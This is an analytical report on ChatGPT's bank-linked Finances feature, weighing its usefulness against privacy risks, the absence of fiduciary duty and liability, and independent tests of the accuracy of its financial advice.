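*Does Financial Education Impact Financial Literacy and Financial Behavior*, Kaiser and Menkhoff's review of 126 studies, found that education worked less well for people on low incomes, and that it was harder to change how people handle debt. This is also a problem for the access argument, and the average doesn't show it, because free guidance would seem most valuable for people on low incomes and for help with debt.

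Other figures look much more favorable but are weaker evidence. In a study of workers' retirement saving reported by the Star-Telegram, those who had asked AI tools for advice were 75% more likely to be saving than those who had taken no advice, and those who had consulted a financial planner were 181% more likely. TIAA reports that 92% of people with an adviser save regularly, against 75% of those without. But people who already intend to save have more reason to seek advice, so the saving may have led to the advice rather than the reverse. The retirement study also grouped chatbots with automated investment services, which can invest money as well as recommend what to do with it.

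### The supporters' reply

OpenAI's answer is that ChatGPT should eventually help people act, for instance through the promised link with Intuit.

There is good reason to think such guidance would help. Choi and colleagues cite research showing that workers tend to keep their default retirement option. They also cite a study by Rossi and Utkus in which automated investment advice improved diversification and returns relative to risk, with larger gains for people whose portfolios had been less diversified. Services of that kind often make the changes themselves, but for now Finances leaves that to the user. In OpenAI's savings example, the most useful suggestion was probably the automatic transfer into savings, which the user would have to set up at the bank.

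Supporters can also say that financial education is a poor comparison. A class may teach someone about credit cards years before they have an expensive balance, while ChatGPT can answer questions when the bill arrives and again the following month. Kaiser and Menkhoff found that the success of financial education depended heavily on its intensity, which partly supports this argument. But the argument holds only if people keep coming back, and someone who is anxious about debt may prefer not to look.

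Even a small effect could justify a free service that reaches millions of people, if the advice is sound and the service doesn't harm users in other ways. OpenAI is unusually well placed to measure that effect. It could offer reminders or savings plans to a random half of the users who agree to take part, then use linked account data to check whether that half had saved more or owed less than the other half after a year.

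## The view that bank data should not go to an AI company

Privacy critics worry mainly about what OpenAI could learn from the data, which read-only access does not limit. At the May launch, Ridhi Shetty, senior policy counsel at the US digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, said in The Record's *Experts warn of privacy risks as AI firms looks to connect* that the information "can reveal deeply personal details about a person's life, habits, vulnerabilities, and relationships", even if ChatGPT cannot see full account numbers or change anything in the accounts. Rosanna Bellini, an assistant professor at New York University, warned in NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT Is Ready to Connect to Your Bank Accounts* that ChatGPT could build revealing profiles from linked accounts.

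The case against sharing bank data with OpenAI combines four arguments. Transactions reveal private facts about health, religion or relationships. People tell a chatbot things they would never type into a budgeting app. OpenAI holds a person's financial records, health questions and private conversations together. Its reasons for holding this information may also change.

### What bank and card records reveal

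Some of these facts require no inference. Anyone who reads a bank statement can see a monthly gift to a mosque, a bill from a fertility clinic or a payment to a divorce lawyer. Gambling can be just as obvious. *Gambling among indebted individuals* draws on about three million lines of gambling transactions from a debt consolidation firm, whose software had already sorted many of them into lottery, casino and sports betting. Nobody had told the firm's customers that researchers might use their records.

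Other traits have to be inferred statistically. In *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025) studied 1.8 million purchases by 4,248 US Amazon customers who had answered a survey about themselves. The researchers trained simple models on 80% of the customers and tested them on the rest. In *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"*, Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito (2026) gave purchase histories from the same collection to a language model that had not been trained on the survey answers.

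Both teams reported AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with the trait above a randomly chosen person without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Trait | Berke and colleagues, trained model | Mitsuhashi and colleagues, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.91 | – |
| Black | 0.81 | – |
| Pregnancy | – | 0.82 |
| Smoking | 0.73 | 0.52 |
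| Diabetes | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Job loss | – | 0.50 |
| Divorce | – | 0.49 |

The two columns cover somewhat different groups of customers, so small gaps between them mean little. Gender, race and pregnancy were clearly detectable, but the language model could not detect a divorce or a lost job. The pregnancy score is less impressive than it looks, because the survey asked about 2021 and the purchases run into 2022. The data therefore often included purchases made after the birth, such as diapers.

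The score for diabetes was 0.82 among people who lived alone and did not share their Amazon account, probably because the survey had asked about the whole household. But that score is uncertain, because only 61 of those people had diabetes and the test group probably included about a dozen of them.

Amazon's records also list individual products. Buying a container for used needles was a strong sign of diabetes, but a bank statement would show only Amazon's name and a total. However, the statement would also show rent and payments to clinics and bars.

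Studies that tried to predict psychological traits from actual bank records have had mixed results. In *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending?*, Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire matched two million spending records from 2,193 users of a UK money management app with their answers to a personality questionnaire. For five broad personality traits, the correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the differences between people. Materialism was easier to predict, with a correlation of 0.33, which accounts for about 11%.

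*Early Behavioral Markers of Loss of Financial Capacity* (Trendl, Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared the UK bank records of 16,742 people who later lost the ability to manage their money with those of 50,226 similar customers. The first group was already spending more on charity, insurance and household bills ten years before a relative or other representative registered to take over their accounts. These are average differences between large groups, and the researchers did not test whether a bank could identify an individual. A bank that could might also use the information to protect that customer from fraud.

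There is less research on mental health. Only five of the studies in the review *Money and mental health*, or 11%, looked at financial behavior such as gambling or spending in bipolar disorder.

None of these studies tested for religion. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) describes a case where an AI system labeled a phone user a member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints because many members lived in the area. Such a guess is close to worthless, but it could do harm if a company acted on it. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) disputes the common assumption that AI can find any sensitive trait in any data, and the scores for divorce and job loss support the paper's objection.

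The inference argument applies to every company that holds the data, including the bank. A major Japanese bank uses Mitsuhashi and colleagues' system to profile tens of millions of customers for marketing. The bank's language model interprets about 50,000 common payment patterns instead of reading each customer's history. Reading every history would be slower but would still cost only between a tenth of a cent and one cent per customer, so a small budgeting app could afford it too. Finance app makers were interested in such profiles well before ChatGPT existed. *Fusing Multifaceted Transaction Data for User Modeling and Demographic Prediction* (2017) described a way to infer users' demographics from their bank transactions.

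### What people tell a chatbot

A budgeting app might show an $1,800 payment to a landlord, but a ChatGPT user might also explain that the payment is a deposit on an apartment because she is leaving her husband, who does not know yet. OpenAI encourages users to add this kind of context.

In a YouGov survey, 13% of Americans, and 23% of those under 30, said they had told a chatbot about a problem or secret that they had not told anyone else. The question was not about money, but people often hide debt and gambling.

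Supporters can rightly reply that users decide what to type, that fuller explanations lead to better advice, and that many people told ChatGPT such things before they could link an account. But a linked account makes it harder to judge how much a question gives away. "Could I afford to live alone?" reveals much more when ChatGPT can see the person's rent, salary and joint account.

This argument applies to other companies' chatbots as well as OpenAI's, but not to human advisers. Anthropic's Claude now offers similar access to bank accounts, with different privacy settings, as Chen (2026) reported in *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances*. Human advisers also hear about divorces and debts, but Shetty pointed out that professional advisers are obliged to protect their clients' privacy.

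### Money, health and private conversations in one place

Many people already ask AI about their health. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 20% of US adults had used AI for medical advice and 15% for personal advice. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that more than a quarter used AI for medical information in a single week in May. "Information" is broader than "advice", which may explain the higher figure. Neither figure shows how many people ask the same chatbot about both health and money.

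When a user shares both bank records and personal conversations with ChatGPT, each helps explain the other. A $40 pharmacy charge could be for almost anything, but it is fairly easy to interpret if the same person asked ChatGPT about an antidepressant's side effects that morning.

Marketers have reason to want both a person's online activity and their bank records. *A Banking Platform to Leverage Data Driven Marketing with Machine Learning* describes a person who watches cooking shows and follows fine-dining accounts online, but buys food at budget supermarkets and eats at fast-food restaurants. Their online activity reflects their aspirations, while their bank records show what they buy. The paper presents transaction data as an advantage that banks have over internet companies, but with Finances, an internet company can have that data too.

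Amazon was in this position before OpenAI. Berke and colleagues note that, besides its store, Amazon owns an online pharmacy and a chain of clinics and offers credit cards. They had no evidence that Amazon uses shopping data in its medical business, and federal privacy rules protect the health records. The argument therefore applies to large companies with many services, whether or not they make AI, and is much weaker against a stand-alone budgeting app.

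Putting a user's financial information in one place is also a security risk. Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at the AI security company Noma Security, told The Record that someone who took over a ChatGPT account might see its owner's balances, debts and goals together. Kelley still considered view-only access "meaningfully safer" than an agent that can move money.

### Trust and incentives

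Shetty noted that OpenAI's launch announcement did not address whether the data could eventually support advertising, "despite the obvious incentives to do so". OpenAI's current terms only partly resolve this question, because a company can change its terms after people have linked their accounts. The incentive has probably grown since October, when Finances became available to free users.

Advertisers could exploit the same weaknesses that make financial guidance useful. According to Neuroscience News' *Your spending data may reveal aspects of your personality*, Gladstone and colleagues warned that financial firms could identify people with low self-control and target them with online ads and direct mail.

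A promise to remove names before sharing or selling data would be weak protection. *Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli et al., 2015) analyzed three months of credit card records for 1.1 million people. The place and time of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of them. Anyone who knew where a colleague had bought lunch on four days could probably find the rest of that colleague's spending in the records.

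The American Banker opinion column *OpenAI wants your bank-account data; can you trust them with it?* argues that OpenAI has not yet earned users' trust with this data. It compares the company with the Medici, Renaissance bankers whose secret account books stayed hidden until 1950. The comparison is a little awkward, since the column also says the Medici kept a separate set of books for the tax authorities. The columnist discloses a likely payment from Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors and admits this may add to the distrust.

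Shannon Reid, president of the wealth management firm Osaic, said there was "no way" she would give her bank details to an "unregulated AI tool" (Cohen, 2026, *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT*). Osaic works with financial advisers, who may lose business to such tools.

The American Banker column also asks whether it is smart to share bank data with anyone except a banker. Sharing it only with bankers would rule out Monarch and Rocket Money as well as ChatGPT. The argument depends on banks keeping the data away from AI companies, and some don't. The Israeli digital bank One Zero, for example, lets customers connect its AI agent to OpenAI's models, according to CTech's *Banks are handing your money to AI*.

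Every company with valuable data has a reason to make more money from it, as the Japanese bank did with its marketing system. An AI company has another reason to use the data, because conversations about money can help train its models. This part of the critics' case depends on a prediction about how OpenAI will behave, which nobody can test yet.

### Budgeting apps, choice and disconnection

Plaid and budgeting apps have handled the same bank data for years, so a person who already uses one gives up less by linking an account to ChatGPT. One such person, who connects bank and investment accounts to the personal finance program Quicken, wrote in a column on longform.social that OpenAI had done "everything mostly right" apart from leaving users to opt out of model training, but still declined to link the accounts to ChatGPT. That position is much more consistent with an objection to combining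 bank records with the other information ChatGPT has about a user than with an objection to companies seeing bank records at all.

Connecting an account is optional, and a user can link a credit card but leave out a checking account. This answers the objection well for adults with accounts in their own name, but poorly for other people who appear in the data. Bellini warned that joint and custodial accounts can expose the finances of a spouse or child who never agreed to share them. Any budgeting app has this problem, but a ChatGPT user can also ask why a spouse's spending has changed and save the answer.

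Disconnecting a bank account from ChatGPT removes the synced data but not past conversations. If ChatGPT has written that a user spent $3,000 at a fertility clinic, that sentence stays in the chat history until the user deletes the conversation. A budgeting app that deletes its transaction data leaves fewer such records behind.

### Public opinion

Most social media comments at the launch were hostile, according to Tom's Guide's *'What sane individual feels comfortable giving this level of access to OpenAI'* (2026), which also warned that bots may have written some of them. Surveys are a better measure of public opinion, and their results are less one-sided.

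In the most relevant survey, by the financial technology company FIS, most Americans were comfortable with AI monitoring their money but not with AI spending it (Randall, 2026, *Most Americans are OK with AI managing their money*). That is fairly encouraging for a read-only feature, but people who are comfortable with AI in general may not be willing to connect their bank accounts to OpenAI.

Only 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025, according to Gallup (2026). In Pew Research Center surveys covered by The Next Web (2026), 71% said AI would make personal data less secure. In a TD Bank survey cited in EMARKETER's *Banks still beat AI on consumer trust* (2026), 85% trusted their bank as a source of information, compared with 62% who trusted AI.

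Attitudes also vary considerably by age. The fraud prevention company SEON asked 2,026 US adults about letting an AI agent use their card details for a purchase they had requested, which is a bigger step than letting ChatGPT read their transactions. Half were uncomfortable with it, according to Bacudo (2026) in *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*. The share was 65% among baby boomers, 34% among millennials and 47% among Gen Z, the youngest group.

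## The view that personal financial advice needs a duty to the client

Some critics think that anyone who gives personal recommendations about money should have to act in the client's interest and be held responsible for bad advice. A fiduciary has to do both, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not one. These critics would therefore object to Finances even if OpenAI kept every bank record safe.

This objection applies even if ChatGPT knows as much as a human adviser. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT who studies AI financial advice, told CNBC that AI clearly has the expertise. Vereckey's *Want to use AI to plan your retirement?* reports that Lo was once skeptical of ChatGPT's advice but became far more optimistic after trying GPT-5.2. He still tells people to take it with "a pound of salt". MIT News quotes him as saying that AI lacks "that fiduciary duty" and cannot suffer for its mistakes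 as a human adviser can. An article on his work from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, notes that human advisers who breach their duty face regulatory penalties, civil liability and sometimes criminal charges.

### Planners, advisory firms and consumer advocates

CFP Board (2026), which certifies US financial planners, told lawmakers in August that AI should strengthen the relationship between planners and clients rather than undermine it. Its chief executive, K. Dane Snowden, said in Kiplinger's *We Gave AI Chatbots 5 Financial Challenges. Here's How They Did* that "there should always be a human accountable."

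The professional bodies do not oppose AI itself. The Financial Planning Standards Board, which sets standards for planners worldwide, said in June guidance that advisers who use AI remain responsible for their advice (InvestmentNews, *Global CFP body says using AI doesn’t change responsibility to clients*, 2026). In a Charles Schwab poll cited by Kiplinger, 57% of advisers already used AI tools in their work.

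A planner who put a client's question to ChatGPT and passed on the answer would be responsible for it. If the client asks ChatGPT directly and gets the same answer, it is much less clear who is responsible. Sebastian Benthall, a research fellow at New York University's law school, called the question "really unresolved" in PYMNTS's *MIT Expert Finds Limits in AI’s Ability to Offer Financial Advice*.

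Advisers raised the same point when Finances launched. In The Daily Upside's *ChatGPT Can Now Give Advice By Linking to Clients’ Bank Accounts*, Andrew Herzog, a certified planner, asked, "If someone got bad advice, would they sue OpenAI?" He thought people who give advice should have something of their own at stake.

In the November interview with Cohen in which she refused to share her bank details, Shannon Reid of Osaic objected to the lack of regulation but did not mention a fiduciary duty. She said AI made "a human in that loop" 100 times more important, partly because advisers help clients with their behavior, such as staying calm when markets fall. But she uses ChatGPT herself, would "love" help finding subscriptions she overpays for, and said that not everybody needs an adviser at every point in life. In her view, people need one when their finances become complicated, for instance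 after an inheritance.

Consumer advocates have been more open to the technology. Well before Finances existed, Micah Hauptman, director of investor protection at the Consumer Federation of America, wrote that AI could lower costs and give investors access to better products. His report, *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Investment Markets* (2024), also warned of risks such as "AI washing", in which firms exaggerate what their AI does.

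### What the duty requires

A fiduciary has two main duties to a client. The duty of care requires learning enough about the client to give suitable advice. The duty of loyalty requires putting the client's interests ahead of the adviser's own and disclosing conflicts, such as a commission on a recommended fund. Advisory firms must also keep records and supervise their staff, which makes it easier to check later what an adviser recommended and why.

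The duty to ask questions may matter most in everyday cases. Kiplinger gave chatbots and certified planners five written scenarios and found that the chatbots gave mostly sound advice but rarely asked follow-up questions. Jeff Judge, a planner who reviewed the answers, said that AI "only answers the question that you ask". The planners worked from the same short scenarios, so the test does not show how much more they would have asked a real client.

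Conflicts of interest are a smaller problem now, but they could grow. If OpenAI earned a fee on credit card applications made through its promised link with Intuit, a user asking how to manage debt would want to know about the fee before following a suggestion to open a new card.

### A 6% loan and a missed retirement match

Suppose an employee earns $60,000 a year and has a $40,000 student loan at 6% interest. Their employer adds 50 cents to their retirement account for every dollar they put in, up to 6% of salary. They have $300 a month to spare, and ChatGPT recommends using it to pay down the loan.

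The employee then misses out on $150 a month in employer contributions. Over three years, the extra loan payments save about $1,000 in interest, but the missed contributions total $5,400. The employee is about $4,400 worse off, before taxes and investment returns.

Paying the loan first can make sense. Some employers take back their contributions if a worker leaves within a few years, and money in a retirement account is hard to reach in an emergency. An adviser would have to ask about both. Linked accounts would show ChatGPT the loan and the paychecks, but not an employer match the user had never claimed.

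ChatGPT did better than this in Kiplinger's test. Its advice to a 35-year-old with credit card debt was to pay off the card quickly, but also to raise retirement contributions from 4% of salary to at least 8%. The human planner, Valerie Rivera, recommended contributing just enough to get the full employer match, because the budget was tight.

If the employee did lose the $4,400, the available remedies would depend on who had given the advice:

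| | Fiduciary planner | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | Must learn enough about the client | Has no fiduciary duty to ask |
| Conflicts of interest | Must put the client first and disclose conflicts | Has no fiduciary duty to disclose them |
| Record | Firm's files | Chat history, unless the user deletes it |
| Supervision | Firm and regulators | OpenAI's own testing and policies |
| Complaints | Firm, regulators and, for certified planners, CFP Board | OpenAI or a consumer protection agency |
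| Compensation | Client must show a breach of duty and a loss | OpenAI's terms limit it to $100 or a year's fees, whichever is higher |

A ChatGPT user has a written record of the full conversation, whereas an adviser's file may contain only a brief note of a phone call. But the user would still have to find someone obliged to act on that record.

A client of a certified planner could complain to CFP Board, which requires its planners to act as fiduciaries whenever they give financial advice. CFP Board (2026) described its complaint process in a May letter to FINRA, which oversees US brokers. CFP Board's staff investigate complaints, and a panel of planners and members of the public can hold a hearing and impose a penalty, from a private censure to a permanent ban on using the CFP title. CFP Board publishes the more serious penalties. But it does not guarantee planners' work, so the client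 would have to seek compensation from the planner or firm.

A ChatGPT user seeking compensation would have to start with OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which say that people use ChatGPT's answers at their "sole risk" and should not treat them as a substitute for professional advice. The terms limit OpenAI's total liability to $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. A free user could therefore recover at most $100, and a Plus subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. The terms also exclude indirect losses, and OpenAI might argue that missed employer contributions are indirect.

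The user would first have to try to settle the dispute informally for up to 60 days. It would then go to individual arbitration, unless the user had opted out within 30 days of opening the account. The terms prohibit class actions but allow individual claims in small claims court. These limits apply only as far as the law permits, so a court or arbitrator could set the cap aside.

### Limits on recovering money from human advisers

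In practice, a human adviser's client may not recover the $4,400 either. Many lawyers would not take a case over such a small sum, and a fiduciary who asked sensible questions and gave reasonable advice is not liable just because it turned out badly.

Even investors who win in FINRA arbitration collect nothing on about one in four awards, often because the firm has gone bankrupt or closed, according to CFP Board's letter. About 37 cents of every dollar awarded in 2024 remained unpaid. The true shortfall is probably larger, because investors often drop claims that seem unlikely to pay, as PIABA's *Investors’ Attorneys Want $100M FINRA Fee Rebate for Unpaid Arbitration Awards* points out. PIABA represents investors' lawyers, who would gain from a better payment system. These figures cover only disputes with brokers, many of whom are not fiduciaries.

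A client is much more likely to recover money from a large, insured firm than from a failed brokerage. A small brokerage may owe a client $4,400 and be unable to pay, whereas OpenAI could easily pay that amount but its contract does not require it to.

### Advisers' interests and their record

Supporters of Finances can point out that advisers have a commercial interest in this objection. Osaic has more than 10,000 advisers. Cohen reported that fears about Meta's AI agent, Muse, pushed down the shares of LPL Financial and Charles Schwab in September. In one of the four futures that CFP Board (2025) sketched for the profession, AI firms thrive while many planners "face displacement".

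That is a good reason to examine the advisers' argument closely, but not to dismiss it. Lo makes much the same argument, and he also wants to build an AI adviser that is "a true fiduciary", according to MIT News. Such a system would compete with human advisers.

Financial firms have not applied the principle consistently to their own products. Fortune (2026) reported that Fidelity's chatbot, Freya, answers customers' personal finance questions while making clear that its answers are not advice. Schwab's chief executive said in May that the firm could soon use AI to serve clients with less than $1 million. A customer with modest savings who chooses an established firm over ChatGPT might therefore still be served by a chatbot.

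Many people who buy financial products have never had a fiduciary. Scott Kahan, a certified planner, told a Senate hearing that there were about 107,000 CFP professionals and "hundreds of thousands of so-called 'financial advisors'", according to CFP Board's *April 2026 Public Policy Update* (2026). Some advisers without the CFP title are fiduciaries, but others are salespeople. A 2024 federal rule would have extended the duty to more retirement advice. Courts struck it down, and in March the Labor Department restored an older, narrower test, according to CFP Board's *March 2026 Public Policy Update* (2026). A chatbot that earns nothing from the recommendation could be an improvement for someone whose alternative is a salesperson on commission.

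Human advice can also be poor. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012), trained actors with different investment portfolios visited US advisers. The advisers often encouraged them to chase recent returns and recommended funds with higher fees, even to those who already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) examined US records from 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found new ones in the industry within a year.

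These studies weaken the claim that a human adviser is a safe choice and suggest that legal duties often fail to prevent bad advice, but they do not show that the duties are useless. Researchers could count misconduct because regulators publish advisers' disciplinary records, while ChatGPT users have no comparable record to consult.

### Whether a disclaimer is enough

OpenAI tells users in its launch announcement and help page that ChatGPT does not replace a professional adviser. Its *Service terms* are slightly less clear, because the section stating that OpenAI gives no financial or investment advice through its "financial plugins" does not mention Finances by name.

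Brenda Leong, who leads the AI division of the law firm ZwillGen, thinks users also bear some responsibility. She said in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* that people should understand that a chatbot is "definitely not your lawyer, your doctor, or your financial adviser".

Survey results differ on how carefully people check financial advice. In CFP Board's *In CFP Professionals We Trust* (2025), 93% of Americans said they verified financial information before acting on it. But that figure includes people who only talked to friends or family, and few people like to admit that they don't check. In an earlier CFP Board survey (2023), 31% of investors said they would be comfortable following a generative AI tool's financial planning advice without checking it elsewhere, though 51% had little or no trust in such advice.

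The South Korean pension experiment and Credit One Bank's survey found that many people act on AI advice about money. Neither compared people who had read a disclaimer with people who had not, so the effect of OpenAI's warnings is unknown.

Even a user who takes the warnings seriously may miss the mistake. The employee with the student loan could check ChatGPT's interest calculation and find it correct, because the error was that ChatGPT never asked about the employer's match. Lo suggests, among other things, asking the AI what information its analysis is missing, which would be more likely to bring up the match. OpenAI advises users to consult a professional, but this is of limited use to people who came to ChatGPT because they could not afford one.

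Marks (2026), in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, argues that companies should not be able to win the kind of trust people place in a fiduciary and then disclaim a fiduciary's duties in their standard terms. He would base those duties on what the AI system actually does for the user, and he thinks courts could start applying them without new legislation. Under that approach, OpenAI might owe little to someone who asks for a list of their subscriptions and much more to someone who asks for a plan to pay off debt.

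If OpenAI owed users this duty, it might refuse harder questions or answer them only for subscribers, which would hurt people without an adviser the most. But OpenAI could adopt only part of the duty. For example, ChatGPT could ask about an employer match before recommending extra loan payments, and tell users whenever OpenAI earns money from a suggested product.

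## How good the advice is

ChatGPT gives mostly sound general advice about saving, debt and investing, and it can quickly show people where their money went. It is less reliable when an answer depends on exact sums, current rules or facts the user has not mentioned. Most independent tests did not use linked accounts, and many used models that OpenAI has since replaced, so they are only a rough guide to how Finances performs today.

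### OpenAI's benchmark

OpenAI built a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, to test ChatGPT's financial answers. More than 50 finance professionals from "leading institutions" graded ChatGPT on difficult personal finance tasks. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the default model for Finances at launch, scored 79 out of 100. GPT-5.5 Pro, which came with the Pro plan, scored 82.5.

Each score is a weighted mix of quality and accuracy. OpenAI did not publish the weights, the tasks or separate scores for quality and accuracy. If the two counted equally, a model with 88 for quality and 70 for accuracy would score 79, as would one with those numbers reversed. Someone deciding how much of a loan to pay off would be much better off with the more accurate model.

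The average score of 79 also doesn't show how ChatGPT fails. Nearly every answer could have had a small flaw, or most could have been excellent and one in five badly wrong. OpenAI gave no score for human planners on the same tasks, so readers can't tell whether a typical planner would have done better. To its credit, OpenAI chose hard tasks and brought in outside experts, and ChatGPT may well do better on everyday questions.

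When the feature launched, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had scored 60% on the FinanceAgent benchmark. Its tasks include analyzing companies' earnings reports, which is closer to a bank analyst's work than to household budgeting.

OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.6 by August and to GPT-6 in October, but its help page doesn't list the model that Finances uses or a newer score. A score for GPT-6 Luna, which free users probably get, would be especially useful because these users are probably less likely than subscribers to have an adviser who could catch a mistake.

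OpenAI also sells a separate version of ChatGPT to banks and analysts. *OpenAI Builds Finance-Focused ChatGPT for Banks and Analysts* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that this version runs on GPT-6 Astra and uses data from providers such as PitchBook. Good results from that product would not show that Finances gives good advice.

### The savings plan in the launch announcement

OpenAI's launch announcement included a plan to save about $705 a month, but a category-by-category check supports only about a third to a half of that.

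The plan used spending from February 1 to May 9, or about 3.22 months. Dividing each total by 3.22 gives a monthly average, and subtracting the proposed limit from that average gives the monthly saving. Groceries are easier to check by the week. The user spent $2,150 over 14 weeks, or about $154 a week, so a limit of $150 saves $4 a week and a limit of $125 saves $29.

| Category | Monthly average | Proposed limit | Monthly saving, recalculated | Monthly saving in the plan |
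|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining | $503 | $450 a month | $53 | $200 |
| Shopping | $388 | $300 a month | $88 | $200 |
| Transportation | $450 | $400 a month | $50 | $150 |
| Groceries and household | $668 | $125–$150 a week | $16–$124 | $125 |
| Subscriptions | $130 | Cancel one or two | $20–$50 | $30 |
| **Total** | **$2,140** | | **$227–$365** | **$705** |

If canceling subscriptions saves $30, as the plan assumes, the recalculated total is about $240 to $345. ChatGPT added its figures correctly, but three of the five are far too high. The grocery figure is correct only if the user keeps to the lower limit every week.

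ChatGPT noted that May had barely begun and that it was relying mostly on February to April. Even if all the spending fell within those three months, the limits would save only about $385 to $495 a month, which is too little to close the gap.

A recent rise in spending could explain more of it. If $650 of the $1,620 spent on dining fell in April, a $450 limit would save $200 compared with that month. The other $970 would cover February, March and nine days of May, at an average of about $434 a month. That is possible, but spending on dining, shopping and transportation would all have had to be about 35% to 50% higher in April than in the rest of the period. ChatGPT warned that shopping could turn into "$500–$700 months", but it reported no such jump. Measuring savings against one expensive month would also be misleading unless ChatGPT told the user.

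The limits would leave the user $155 to $260 a month short of the plan's $500 automatic transfer, or roughly $465 to $790 from June through August.

The user may be able to afford the transfer anyway, since the five categories total about $2,140 a month and the salary is roughly $9,170 a month before tax. But the plan shows no rent, debt payments or existing savings, so the user cannot be sure. Comparing take-home pay with total spending would have been a better starting point than setting limits by category.

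ChatGPT probably proposed savings that sounded reasonable without checking them against the spending it had just listed. Weak math is an unlikely cause, because the calculation only required dividing $1,620 by 3.22, and SiliconANGLE noted that GPT-5.5 had set a record on a test of doctorate-level math. A user could catch the error by asking for the monthly average next to each limit.

One example cannot show how often ChatGPT makes this kind of mistake.

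### Questions about past spending

Finances seems to do better when the user asks what has already happened. Schwartz connected some of his own accounts for TechRadar and asked how much he had spent on eating out this year. ChatGPT broke the total down by restaurant and pointed out a recent rise, which he attributed to warmer weather. He could match several spikes to birthdays and family celebrations.

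He found the list of subscriptions one of the most practical results. When he asked what had changed that month, ChatGPT picked out a few large purchases at unfamiliar shops and asked whether he wanted to know more. After he explained that they were gifts, it treated them as a one-off and told him his everyday spending had stayed fairly steady.

This is a good use of the conversation, because no budgeting software could have identified the gifts from the transactions alone. But Schwartz did not report checking the totals against his statements, and all three questions were about the past. He wrote that the feature "certainly cannot make smarter financial decisions on your behalf". His review is therefore better evidence that Finances is easy to use than that its advice is right.

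In a small test, the budgeting app Cleo gave older models six spending questions that required adding up transactions by merchant or over time. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 13 of the 21 figures right, Claude Sonnet 4 got seven, Gemini Flash 2.5 got six and Cleo's own system got 17.

The ranking means little now because Cleo, which designed the test, competes with the chatbots, and ChatGPT's current models are several generations newer than GPT-4o. Even a system built for this job got four of the 21 figures wrong, which is more informative than the ranking. Current models may rarely make such mistakes when the data is complete, but miscategorized or missing transactions can still lead to a wrong total.

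### Facts, tax rules and arithmetic

Tests without account data can still show whether ChatGPT knows the rules. In 2026 the UK consumer group Which? put 15 common questions to the free versions of five AI tools and marked each answer out of 20 on accuracy, honesty, usefulness, clarity and ethical responsibility. Google's Gemini scored highest, at 68% overall. ChatGPT and Perplexity tied for last at 60%, and both scored 58% for accuracy.

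ChatGPT's accuracy score of 58% was its average mark, 11.6 out of 20. Many partly correct answers could produce that average, so the score does not mean that 42% of its answers were wrong. Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative. OpenAI replied that it got different results when it tested ChatGPT with web search turned on.

When asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT made up a product. It also referred someone who was looking for a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024.

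A user's bank records would not have prevented any of these errors. They show how much cash is in a checking account, but not which savings account pays the most this week or what the tax rate is. OpenAI lists moving idle cash to a higher-yield account among the topics Finances can help with, so the invented product is a relevant warning. Web search can supply current rates if ChatGPT uses it and finds a reliable page. In the test, ChatGPT linked to a Reddit thread when asked how to reduce a local tax.

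ChatGPT did better on other questions. As a group, the tools did best on paying off debt, the amount of the UK state pension, and equity release, which lets older homeowners borrow against their homes. When Which? asked how much it could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT asked about salary and deposit before answering. That is more encouraging than Kiplinger's test, in which chatbots rarely asked follow-up questions.

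British tests may also understate how well ChatGPT would serve Americans, because the tools tended to rely on US information unless a question mentioned the UK. When asked about travel insurance for someone with an existing illness, ChatGPT cited American websites and said that insurers look back 60 to 180 days. British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years. Finances is available only in the US, where relying on US information would usually help.

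MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?* describes a broader test that Which? ran in September 2025. ChatGPT scored 64%, according to TechRound. The 40 questions in that test also covered subjects such as law, health and travel, so ChatGPT's lower score in 2026 does not show that it got worse.

In a larger British test reported in September 2026, the financial technology firm Saturn found that AI models gave wrong answers 57% of the time on average, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026). *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports the same figure. But *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* (Chen, 2026) describes the answers as "incorrect or incomplete", which is a much broader category than wrong answers.

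Saturn tested 18 models on 121 questions, and the share of incorrect or incomplete answers rose to 88% for complex questions. Some mistakes were serious. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, gave pension advice that could have led to a £17,500 tax charge, and a Gemini model wrongly told a borrower that pausing mortgage payments would not affect their credit score. However, the 88% figure is an average across 18 models and a poor estimate for any one of them. It also combines incorrect and incomplete answers, and leaving out a minor exception is far less harmful than triggering a tax bill.

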